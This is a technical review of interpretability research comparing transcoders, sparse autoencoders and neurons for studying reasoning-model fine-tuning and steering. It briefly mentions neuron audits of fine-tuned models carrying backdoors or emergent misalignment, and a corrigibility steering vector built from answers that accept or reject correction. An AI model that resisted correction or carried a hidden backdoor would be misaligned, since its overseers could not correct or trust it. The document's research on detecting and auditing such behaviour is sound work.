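*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, cautions that the SAEs may be too small to capture every relevant feature and that a feature's effect can change during post-training. A latent that controls some behaviour in the finished model may therefore have done something else when it began to grow, so researchers would need to repeat the steering test at earlier checkpoints.

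## Reasoning training read through transcoders, SAEs and neurons

A latent can keep its direction and activation throughout training but gain a new effect because the layers that read it have changed. An SAE cannot reveal this, but a transcoder can if the change is in an MLP. The MLP's neurons provide a third set of coordinates, which doesn't require training a dictionary. Researchers have used all three on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

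### Representation and computation

Suppose an MLP multiplies the strength of a "doubt" direction by some gain and writes the result to a direction that makes the word "wait" more likely. Fine-tuning could make "wait" more likely by raising the gain, or by changing an earlier layer so that the doubt direction is stronger in the MLP's input.

| What fine-tuning does | Doubt | Gain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
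| Teaches this MLP to use doubt | 1 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| Makes an earlier layer send more doubt | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 4 |

An SAE on the MLP's output would show a rise of 2 in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart by giving the old and new MLPs the same input. The outputs will differ in the first case and match in the second.

A second SAE on the MLP's input would also settle this example, but real MLPs are harder to follow. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one SAE feature to another through an MLP can therefore produce an intractably large circuit.

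### A sparse adapter beside a frozen MLP

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, adapted the transcoder to compare two models. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on 800,000 transcripts from its much larger model R1. Hu and colleagues kept the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings, put the base model's MLPs back in, and froze everything. They then trained a transcoder T beside each MLP so that, for the same input x,

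MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Each of the 28 layers has its own T with 8,192 latents, about 229,000 in total. Training pushes the patched model to match the reasoning model's activations and next-token probabilities, and an L1 penalty keeps the latents sparse. Two further loss terms penalise any difference in the final output when one model's activations are passed through the remaining layers of the other. Without these terms, the activations still matched closely, but swapping adapter layers into the reasoning model disturbed its predictions more.

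A crosscoder learns features for both models, and researchers must then work out which belong to only one. Every adapter latent, by contrast, is part of the difference by construction. However, the text that activates an adapter latent shows only what triggers the new computation, and the base model may already have represented that text in the same way.

Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

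| Model | Disagreement with the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid (reasoning model with the base MLPs, no adapter) | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter, 0.1 active latents per layer | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter, 10 active latents per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly, no sparsity | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapter uses only about three latents per token across the whole network. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Their responses were as long as the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on the easier mathematics problems to 13,000 on the AIME 2025 competition exam. The hybrid's responses averaged about 1,200 tokens.

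### What the adapter assumes

The design can only describe changes in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues justify this with the hybrid, which hardly reasons even though it has the reasoning model's attention and embeddings, because its MLPs come from the base model. This shows that the changes outside the MLPs are not enough on their own. Testing whether the MLP changes are enough on their own would take the opposite hybrid, with reasoning MLPs and base attention.

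The other changes matter. Disagreement fell by 30 percentage points between the base model and the densest adapter, and the hybrid accounts for 10.7 of those points. If reasoning training made an attention layer attend to an earlier step, the adapter would benefit but have no latent for that change.

The hybrid's short responses also exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because about 32% of them degenerated into repetition and Hu and colleagues counted tokens only up to that point. The adapter they chose to study closely, with 1.4 active latents per layer, degenerated in 8% of responses, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

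The other assumption is that the change is sparse. Sparse latents alone are not evidence for this, because an L1 penalty would produce a sparse description of any change. The better evidence is that fine-tuning the MLPs with no sparsity constraint barely improved on the densest adapter, so a sparse description was enough to imitate the difference on this text.

Hu and colleagues attribute the unrecovered accuracy mainly to training data. They trained the adapters on 50,000 transcripts from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and MLPs fine-tuned on the same transcripts fell short by a similar amount. This convincingly explains the size of the gap, but it doesn't identify what the adapters failed to learn. Anything the reasoning model learned from R1 that QwQ's transcripts rarely require would be missing from the adapters and from any list of their latents.

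An adapter is also a trained dictionary. Hu and colleagues trained five adapters at different sparsity levels, but interpreted the latents of only one and did not report a second seed.

### Counting the new features

A language model sorted 7,000 of the adapter's latents by the text they fired on and the words they promoted. It put 48% in general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% in technical content from mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% involved behaviors distinctive of reasoning models, such as expressing uncertainty or checking an answer.

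From this, Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by adding domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. They call the measure rough. It gives every latent equal weight, however large its effect, and it depends on how finely the adapter divides each concept. By their criterion, 4,812 latents, or about 170 per layer, promote one of four hesitation words ("wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively").

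In one useful control, the same judge classified the MLP neurons of both models and labelled 3% as reasoning-specific in each. The adapter's 8.6% should therefore be compared with 3%, not zero. Because the two models behave so differently, the matching percentages also show that counting neurons this way may detect little of what training changed.

### Why the model writes "wait"

Hu and colleagues studied hesitation more closely on one AIME problem, where the patched model reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next word was then "Wait". They built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each token and latent contributed to that prediction. Most of the contribution came from latents that directly promote hesitation words. Those latents received input from the token embeddings and from a group of "template" latents that fire only on the formatting around the user's prompt.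 The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and no latent for verification or doubt appeared in the graph.

They tested this account by removing both groups from the adapter, and by adding the same groups to the hybrid, which almost never hesitates.

| Latents present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Full adapter without hesitation or template latents | 0.5 |
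| Hybrid with template latents only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation latents only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both | 8.2 |

The drop from 5.5 to 1.5 is unsurprising, because the researchers chose these latents because they promote hesitation words. The effects they did not select for are more informative. Removing both groups, 2.4% of all latents, cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Altering 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect on hesitation. Suppressing the chosen latents in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly lowered accuracy, so the result is not limited to the patched model.

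The claim that hesitation is unrelated to doubt about the answer is less certain, because the adapter cannot represent changes in attention. If the reasoning model learned to use attention to detect an unreliable step, the graph could miss it.

Because a rule defines the two groups, another laboratory could train a new adapter, apply the same rule and check whether removing the latents has the same effect. This would test reproducibility more fairly than looking for the same 5,623 latents.

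### Do SAE "reasoning features" follow reasoning?

Most SAE studies of reasoning compare the latents active on chains of thought with those active on other text. But chains of thought have their own vocabulary, so a latent that detects the word "wait" would look like a reasoning feature. Some of these studies, such as *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), assume that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to one direction.

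*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an SAE might capture the vocabulary of reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Suppose an activation contains a cue word at strength 1 and a reasoning process, also of length 1, that takes a different form each time and so spreads over 100 directions at 0.1 each. If the directions are perpendicular and the L1 weight is 0.4, the best sparse code reduces every value by 0.2 and sets any value below 0.2 to zero. This leaves the cue word at 0.8 and removes the reasoning process. The example is idealised, since a real SAE could learn latents for common combinations of directions.

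To see whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into the web text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the latents responded. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, 77% responded with mathematics problems and 59% with general questions.

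These figures include weak responses, because a latent counted if its average rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under any of several ways of inserting the words. If we require 0.8, the figures for the Llama reasoning model fall to 46% and 25%.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detected, write non-reasoning text meant to activate it, and paraphrase reasoning text to avoid activating it. Many latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". By the researchers' criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

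This is strong evidence against labelling a latent "reasoning" just because it fires on chains of thought. The result of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret, because many ordinary latents would fail the same test. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma 2 does not fire on "short", so a determined search would find counterexamples to it too. Running the same search on latents for an uncontroversial feature, such as French text, would show how demanding the test is. The researchers also cut the text into pieces of 64 tokens, which is short for an argument with several steps. They acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, none of which would pass alone.

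They also tried steering with the top three latents from one SAE, and none of them improved accuracy. One lowered the score on a four-option science test from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so this latent probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all.

### The two instruments compared

None of these studies applies an SAE and a transcoder adapter to the same pair of models, so we can't attribute any difference in their conclusions to the instrument alone. The conclusions are also closer than the figures of 8.6% and zero make them appear. Hu and colleagues' judge counted a latent as reasoning-related if it promoted "wait" or fired on "hmm", but Ma and colleagues' test is designed to reject such latents. Hu and colleagues also gave the judge examples only from reasoning transcripts, so it had no evidence of whether a latent would fire on the same word in other text, such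 as a recipe.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used crosscoders to compare base models with reasoning models and found latents for self-reflection and verification that looked exclusive to the reasoning models. The base model also had a latent related to self-reflection, but steering with it did not make that model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark concluded that this latent probably represented only the word "wait".

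In Hu and colleagues' graphs, the hesitation latents take most of their input from token embeddings and the base model's existing representations, and little from other new latents. This suggests that the base model already represented hesitation words such as "wait", and that the MLPs may have learned during training when to produce them. An SAE would mainly show that the "wait" direction had become more active, whereas the adapter shows which new steps activate it. This account combines evidence from different models, though. To test it directly, one could train an SAE on the same Qwen pair and apply Ma and colleagues' word-insertion test to both sets of latents.

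### Neurons as fixed coordinates

An MLP neuron is one entry of the vector between the layer's two matrices, after the nonlinear function. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because they are hard to interpret individually. But neurons, unlike directions in the residual stream, can't be rotated without changing the network, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

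In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons are also a compact description. They looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after subjects such as "the parents", with every other unit held at its average. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. SAE latents did no better. Neurons also leave no residual, since they are the model's actual values.

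Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers used the MLP's output, which has no special axes and needed about 100 times as many units. They also ranked units using a noisier attribution method to estimate each one's contribution. In the new experiments, neurons still did worse than SAE latents with that older method. A count of neurons can therefore depend on the attribution method, even though it doesn't depend on a dictionary. The main benchmark is also easy, with four sentence templates.

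*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a broader claim for neurons. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, considering positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the transcoder adapter paper, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

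A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a model with 35 billion parameters raised its loss by only 2.9%. But with the same allowance for loss, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the smallest Gemma 3 model still needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Those lists are too long to read, so researchers will have to group or rank the neurons, and those choices can affect the result much as dictionary width does.

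### Does a neuron keep its meaning?

Neurons have an advantage for measuring fine-tuning because each neuron in the base model corresponds to the neuron with the same index in the fine-tuned one, such as neuron 2,760 in both. Researchers don't have to match features or choose a dictionary seed or width, but they still need repeated fine-tuning runs for comparison.

They also still have to interpret the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on when it fires, does not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons' outputs instead, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled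 cases or fewer.

A fixed number does not guarantee a fixed meaning either. A neuron adds its activation a times an output vector w to the residual stream, and fine-tuning can change both:

a₂w₂ − a₁w₁ = (a₂ − a₁)w₁ + a₂(w₂ − w₁)

The first term is a change in how strongly the model uses the neuron's old function, and the second is a change in what the neuron writes. If a neuron's activation stays at 3 while its output vector changes direction, a comparison of activations shows no change. The input weights can also change, so that the neuron fires on different text. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

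Researchers therefore have to measure whether neurons keep their meanings through a particular fine-tune. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with its base version, including models with backdoors and emergent misalignment. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This is encouraging for audits of narrow fine-tunes, but training on 800,000 reasoning transcripts is a much larger intervention. For a pair of models like Hu and colleagues', researchers could compare each neuron's output vector and strongest examples before and after training, then restore the old weights one neuron at a time to see whether the behaviour changes.

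## Steering effects read through different dictionaries

Restoring a neuron's old weights changes the model itself, whereas steering only adds a vector to its activations:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α its strength. Several studies above used steering to check whether a latent mattered, as with the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Steering is also a good test of the dictionaries themselves because, unlike with fine-tuning, researchers know exactly what change they made.

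Researchers use dictionaries to explain steering vectors found by other means, to supply steering vectors, and to measure the side effects of steering. The choice of dictionary matters for each use, but for different reasons.

### Explaining a steering vector

The usual way to find a steering vector doesn't use a dictionary. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built one this way for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model 340 multiple-choice questions, each once with an answer that accepts correction and once with an answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences between the two activations. The vector has as many entries as an activation, so an SAE encoder can take it as input and output latent values.

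They did this with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 14, then encoded a vector of zeros for comparison. These four latents were among the top five for both vectors:

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A vector of zeros contains no concepts, so any latents it activates must come from the encoder's constant offset, b in z = σ(Eh + b). The offset is large because ordinary activations share a component, whatever the text. This component has a strongly negative dot product with latent 4888's encoder direction, which an offset of about 86 cancels. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the offset.

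Suppose the dot product is −80 on a prompt that shows corrigibility and −84 on one that doesn't, and the offset is 86.

| Input to the encoder | Dot product | Latent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigible prompt | −80 | 6 |
| Other prompt | −84 | 2 |
| Difference between them | 4 | 90 |
| Difference, ten times longer | 40 | 126 |

The latent differs by 4 between the prompts, but encoding the difference gives 90. Stretching the steering vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because it doesn't bring back the shared component. (The fine-tuning differences that Prasanth K passed through Gemma Scope SAEs had the same problem.)

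An SAE's latents also can't be negative, so they can't show that a vector weakens a concept. This matters because 51.2% of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt fired more strongly on the non-corrigible ones. A decrease in one latent can also look like an increase in another. Latent 14004 fired on the non-corrigible prompts but not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt. A vector of length 5 that points exactly away from latent 14004 has a dot product of 4.1 with latent 3517's direction. An encoder with no offset would give 0 for latent 14004 and 4.1 for latent 3517, as if steering had strengthened latent 3517's concept.

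Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting the latents. In the example above, this gives 6 − 2 = 4, or −4 if the prompts are swapped. However, each encoding adds its own reconstruction error. They left testing the method to future work.

Steering can also be measured while it is applied, by encoding both the original activation h and the steered activation h + αv with the SAE and subtracting the first encoding from the second. The difference depends on the token as well as the steering vector v, because adding αv can move a latent above its threshold on one token but not on another. Researchers therefore have to average over many tokens and report the steering strength α. A very large α can also move the activation outside the range the SAE was trained on.

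Another option is to keep the decoder directions and find their coefficients with a different algorithm. This avoids the offset, but once negative coefficients are allowed, two directions with a cosine of −0.82 can describe nearly the same vector with different coefficients. A better test of any such explanation is to rebuild the vector from the named latents and steer the model with it. Earlier studies reviewed by Mayne and colleagues found that rebuilt vectors often lost much of their effect, and that removing seemingly irrelevant latents sometimes improved the steering.

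### Fifteen dictionaries, one steering task

Researchers can avoid the encoder by steering with a latent's decoder direction. But they still have to choose which dictionary to take the direction from, and in most studies they try only one.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tried fifteen. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from telescope images and other survey data, including a mask that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels lowered the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy by 79%, although the image was unchanged. Kendiukhov wanted a vector that would undo this when added to the activations halfway through the model's encoder. The score is recovery:

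recovery = (steered estimate − estimate with moved mask) / (estimate with true mask − estimate with moved mask)

The fifteen BatchTopK dictionaries had three widths and three sparsity levels, with two extra seeds at each width for the middle sparsity level. All were trained on the same activations. For each one, Kendiukhov built a vector from the latents that fired much more with the true mask than with the moved one, scaled it to a fixed length, and tested it on the same 192 galaxies. These are the results with 32 active latents:

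| Width | Recovery with each of three seeds | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% | 3.1–3.2% |
| 32,768 | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% | 4.8–5.1% |

A random vector of the same length recovered 13.4%. All fifteen dictionaries did better, so all of them had learned something related to the mask. But the difference between the average activations with true and moved masks, which takes one subtraction to compute, recovered 64.3%, and only two dictionaries beat it. PCA recovered even more, at 68 to 73%.

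At a width of 2,048, two seeds roughly match the difference in means and the third falls far short. All three dictionaries leave 4.9% of the variance unexplained, so a researcher could not have picked out the third by its reconstruction. Across all fifteen dictionaries, the correlation between unexplained variance and recovery is about 0.33, so steering tended to work slightly better with dictionaries that reconstruct worse. With so few dictionaries this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the usual practice of choosing the dictionary that reconstructs best.

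Kendiukhov concludes that a steering test with a single seed is uninformative about dictionaries. This is right for comparisons with the difference in means but a little too strong in general. All three seeds at a width of 8,192 did worse than all six at the other widths, so the experiment detected a difference between widths. Some of the spread between seeds also comes from the hardware, which did not reproduce training runs exactly.

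The experiment may also underrate dictionaries, since Kendiukhov chose latents by how differently they fired rather than by their effect when added. Wang and colleagues used a similar ranking but then tested the latents by steering, which might have helped here too, especially with the weaker dictionaries.

### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

The largest comparison on language models is less favourable to SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect a concept in text and make the model write about it, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

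| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

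A method that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. To see how a probe can detect well but steer badly, suppose a concept has direction (1, 0) and an unrelated one has direction (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) measures the first concept perfectly, since its dot product with the second is zero. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the first concept by 2 and lowers the second by 1.

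Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, and they acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' low score. If a latent labelled "baseball" represents summer, steering with it will fail the baseball test however well it steers toward summer.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation by relabeling Gemma Scope latents on Gemma 2 9B. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched latents to tags by how well each latent's firing predicted the tag. They removed latents with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches on each site. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, though not as well as prompting. A random sample of latents with their original labels scored about as low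 as in AxBench, so the change of judge or test questions can't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do, but it doesn't show that SAEs would match LoRA on AxBench's own concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent, while the LoRA models were tested on AxBench's concepts without this selection. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, probably because they were simpler.

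Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench, so the separate strengths that Jørgensen and Hansen choose for each latent probably don't explain the better scores. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all, and present their separate strengths as an improvement on it.

### Measuring side effects with an effects matrix

Steering with one latent usually changes others. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) measured these changes by generating text with and without steering, passing both sets back through the model, and taking the difference between their average latent values. This avoids the encoder problem that Mayne and colleagues identified, because the SAE encodes only activations from text.

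They applied it to Gemma 2 2B with a 16,384-latent SAE at layer 12. One latent fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next, rather than write about months. A latent's label can therefore correctly describe the text that activates it and still be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output.

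The researchers measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear rule to predict them:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every latent, and M is the effects matrix, with one column per latent. To target latent j, they took the column M_j and subtracted the part associated with changes common to most steering vectors:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

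A language model then scored the steered text for staying on topic and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. Averaged over nine topics, the new vectors scored 0.360, compared with 0.217 for differences in means and 0.129 for the latents' own decoder directions. The gap was largest for London, where the new vector scored 0.538, the difference in means 0.048 and the decoder direction 0.006. The London latent was therefore very useful as a target for the new vector, even though adding its own decoder direction was almost useless.

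The advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 9B, where the average scores were 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218, and the difference in means scored highest on four topics. The method can only target what the dictionary contains, and the SAE for that model had no latent that fired only on London, so the researchers combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

The topic scores don't depend on an SAE, but the list of side effects does. For the month latent, the largest side effect by far was in a latent that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Another dictionary might have no such latent, and the main side effect would then appear to be something else.

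### Predicting side effects in advance

Generating text for every latent is slow. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether properties of a latent could predict its side effects before steering with it. The properties included how close its decoder direction is to its neighbours, how often it fires alongside other latents, and how strongly its direction changes the next-token scores when passed straight to the output.

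Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models, adding each latent's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token. Stability is the average cosine, ignoring its sign, between the change in next-token scores on one text and the average change over all texts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in next-token scores. A ridge regression on the latents' properties predicted both measures better than firing frequency or activation strength alone did, but the gains were much smaller in Gemma than in the other models.

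Duan then used the predictions to choose latents that should steer cleanly and latents that shouldn't, and compared them on new texts. These are the results for the main set of predictors in each model:

| Model and SAE type | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ReLU | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 | Stability |
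| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral |

The best single predictor of collateral also varied. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, and in Llama it was the effect of the latent's direction on the output. Because every model came with its own SAE, we can't tell from the table whether these differences come from the models, the sparsity mechanisms or something else about the dictionaries.

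A second experiment on Llama shows the effect of width more clearly. Duan kept the model, layers and texts the same but replaced the 32,000-latent SAEs with 128,000-latent ones. The side effects were still predictable, but choosing clean latents no longer reduced collateral. It improved only stability, and only when the choice was based on the latents' direct effects on the output. Since the model was the same, this difference is basis dependence. Its cause is hard to trace further because the wider SAEs supplied both the steering directions and the later latents used to count collateral.

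Collateral counts depend on how finely the dictionary divides concepts, just as counts of latents changed by fine-tuning do. GPT-2's higher collateral in the table therefore doesn't mean that steering disturbs GPT-2 more than Llama.

A strength of 1 is also far below what people use to control a model's writing. Jørgensen and Hansen set latents to values from 100 to 575, and Chalnev and colleagues' London vector worked best at a strength of about 100. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral already weakened when Duan raised the strength from 1 to 2. If a latent looks clean at strength 1, researchers should test it again at the strength they intend to use.

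### Which token to measure

Even if two dictionaries contain nearly the same latent, researchers may measure its effect on different tokens. A latent fires on many tokens. By convention, researchers test it on the token where it fires most strongly, and the dictionary determines which token that is.

Suppose removing a concept changes the model's output by 0.1 on token A and by 0.5 on token B. One dictionary's latent has values of 3.0 on A and 2.9 on B, and the other's has 2.9 on A and 3.0 on B. The two latents are almost identical, but if each effect is measured at the token where the latent is highest, the first has an effect of 0.1 and the second has an effect of 0.5.

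In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) matched latents by decoder direction across six Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer. Only 30 to 48% of matched latents fired hardest on the same token, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even among near-duplicates, only 60.2% did.

Noël trained six TopK SAEs from the same starting weights on each of two Gemma models, varying one training choice at a time. On Gemma 2 2B, a latent fired hardest on the same token in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Picking at random from the tokens where the latent fired in each SAE would have produced a match 3.5% of the time. Noël then removed each latent at one token at a time, measured the resulting KL divergence, and calculated how much of its variance came from the same latent having different effects in different dictionaries.

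| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | The same tokens for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement between the dictionaries therefore came from where the effects were measured. The 0.0% means that the remaining disagreement was too small to detect, though there may still be some. With another reasonable rule for choosing shared tokens, the figure for Gemma 3 1B was 6.3%, so the size of the improvement is less certain for that model. More test text doesn't solve the problem, because each latent's tokens are then selected from a larger pool. When Noël increased the text sixteenfold, agreement on Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%.

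The shared-token results cover only latents that fire on a common token in all six dictionaries. These made up 55% of the latents tested in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Gemma 3 1B. The six SAEs were also trained on only 12 million tokens, although the disagreement among Gemma Scope SAEs shows that longer training doesn't remove the problem.

Noël studied removing latents rather than adding steering vectors. But when researchers test a steering vector on the texts that most activate its latent, their choice of texts also depends on the dictionary. Duan partly avoided this by mixing those texts with random ones and others that barely activated the latent. A fair comparison of steering vectors from two dictionaries would add both, scaled to the same length, to the same tokens.

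### Are learned coordinates better than arbitrary ones?

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) compares SAE latents with random rotations of the same latents' contributions. The comparison provides evidence that a dictionary's axes are meaningfully better than arbitrary, although the results so far might suggest otherwise.

They took the 16 strongest latents on a prompt and removed different combinations of them from the activation, leaving everything else in place. They tested how well the sum of the latents' separate effects predicted the effect of removing each combination. If the layers after the SAE were linear, the prediction would be perfect for any choice of axes. Because they are nonlinear, the effects may be closer to additive along some axes than others.

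Suppose three latents contribute (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to an activation, and the rest of the model adds up the positive entries. Each latent alone gives an output of 1, and all three give 3, so their effects add exactly. Suppose instead that the contributions are (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), which are also perpendicular unit vectors with the same sum. Each alone now gives 1.33, so adding the separate effects predicts 4 for all three, but the true output is still 3.

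The researchers made rotations of this kind, which preserve both the space that the contributions span and their total. They compared the share of variance in the model's behaviour that separate effects could not explain, using three models and six tasks. The SAE latents had a lower share in all 18 comparisons, but the size of the advantage varied a great deal:

| Model and task | SAE latents | Random rotations |
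|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, subject–verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, identifying who receives an object | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

A result of 18 out of 18 is strong evidence that the axes an SAE learns are related to how the model processes activations. It doesn't show that they are the only good axes, because the test compared them with random rotations, not with a second trained dictionary. Two SAEs trained with different seeds could both beat the rotations and still differ in which latents matter.

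Part of the advantage could also come from the sizes of the contributions. If one latent's contribution is much larger than those of the other 15, the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on whether that latent is present, so the effects are nearly additive however complicated the later layers are. A random rotation spreads the large contribution over many pieces, so the later layers receive many intermediate amounts of it. Comparing the latents with alternative axes whose contributions vary similarly in size would show how much of the result this explains.

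SAEs that reconstructed better didn't reliably make the effects of combinations easier to predict. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had little relation to how often the additive prediction got an effect's direction wrong, or to how far its top-ranked combination fell short of the true best.

Adding several latents to steer a model has much less predictable effects than removing latents that are already active. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations of these directions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including an effect for every pair reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.59 to 0.78. Some interaction is expected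 because a vector added at one layer changes the activations to which later vectors are added. Even with a good dictionary, researchers who plan to steer with several latents at once need to test the combination.
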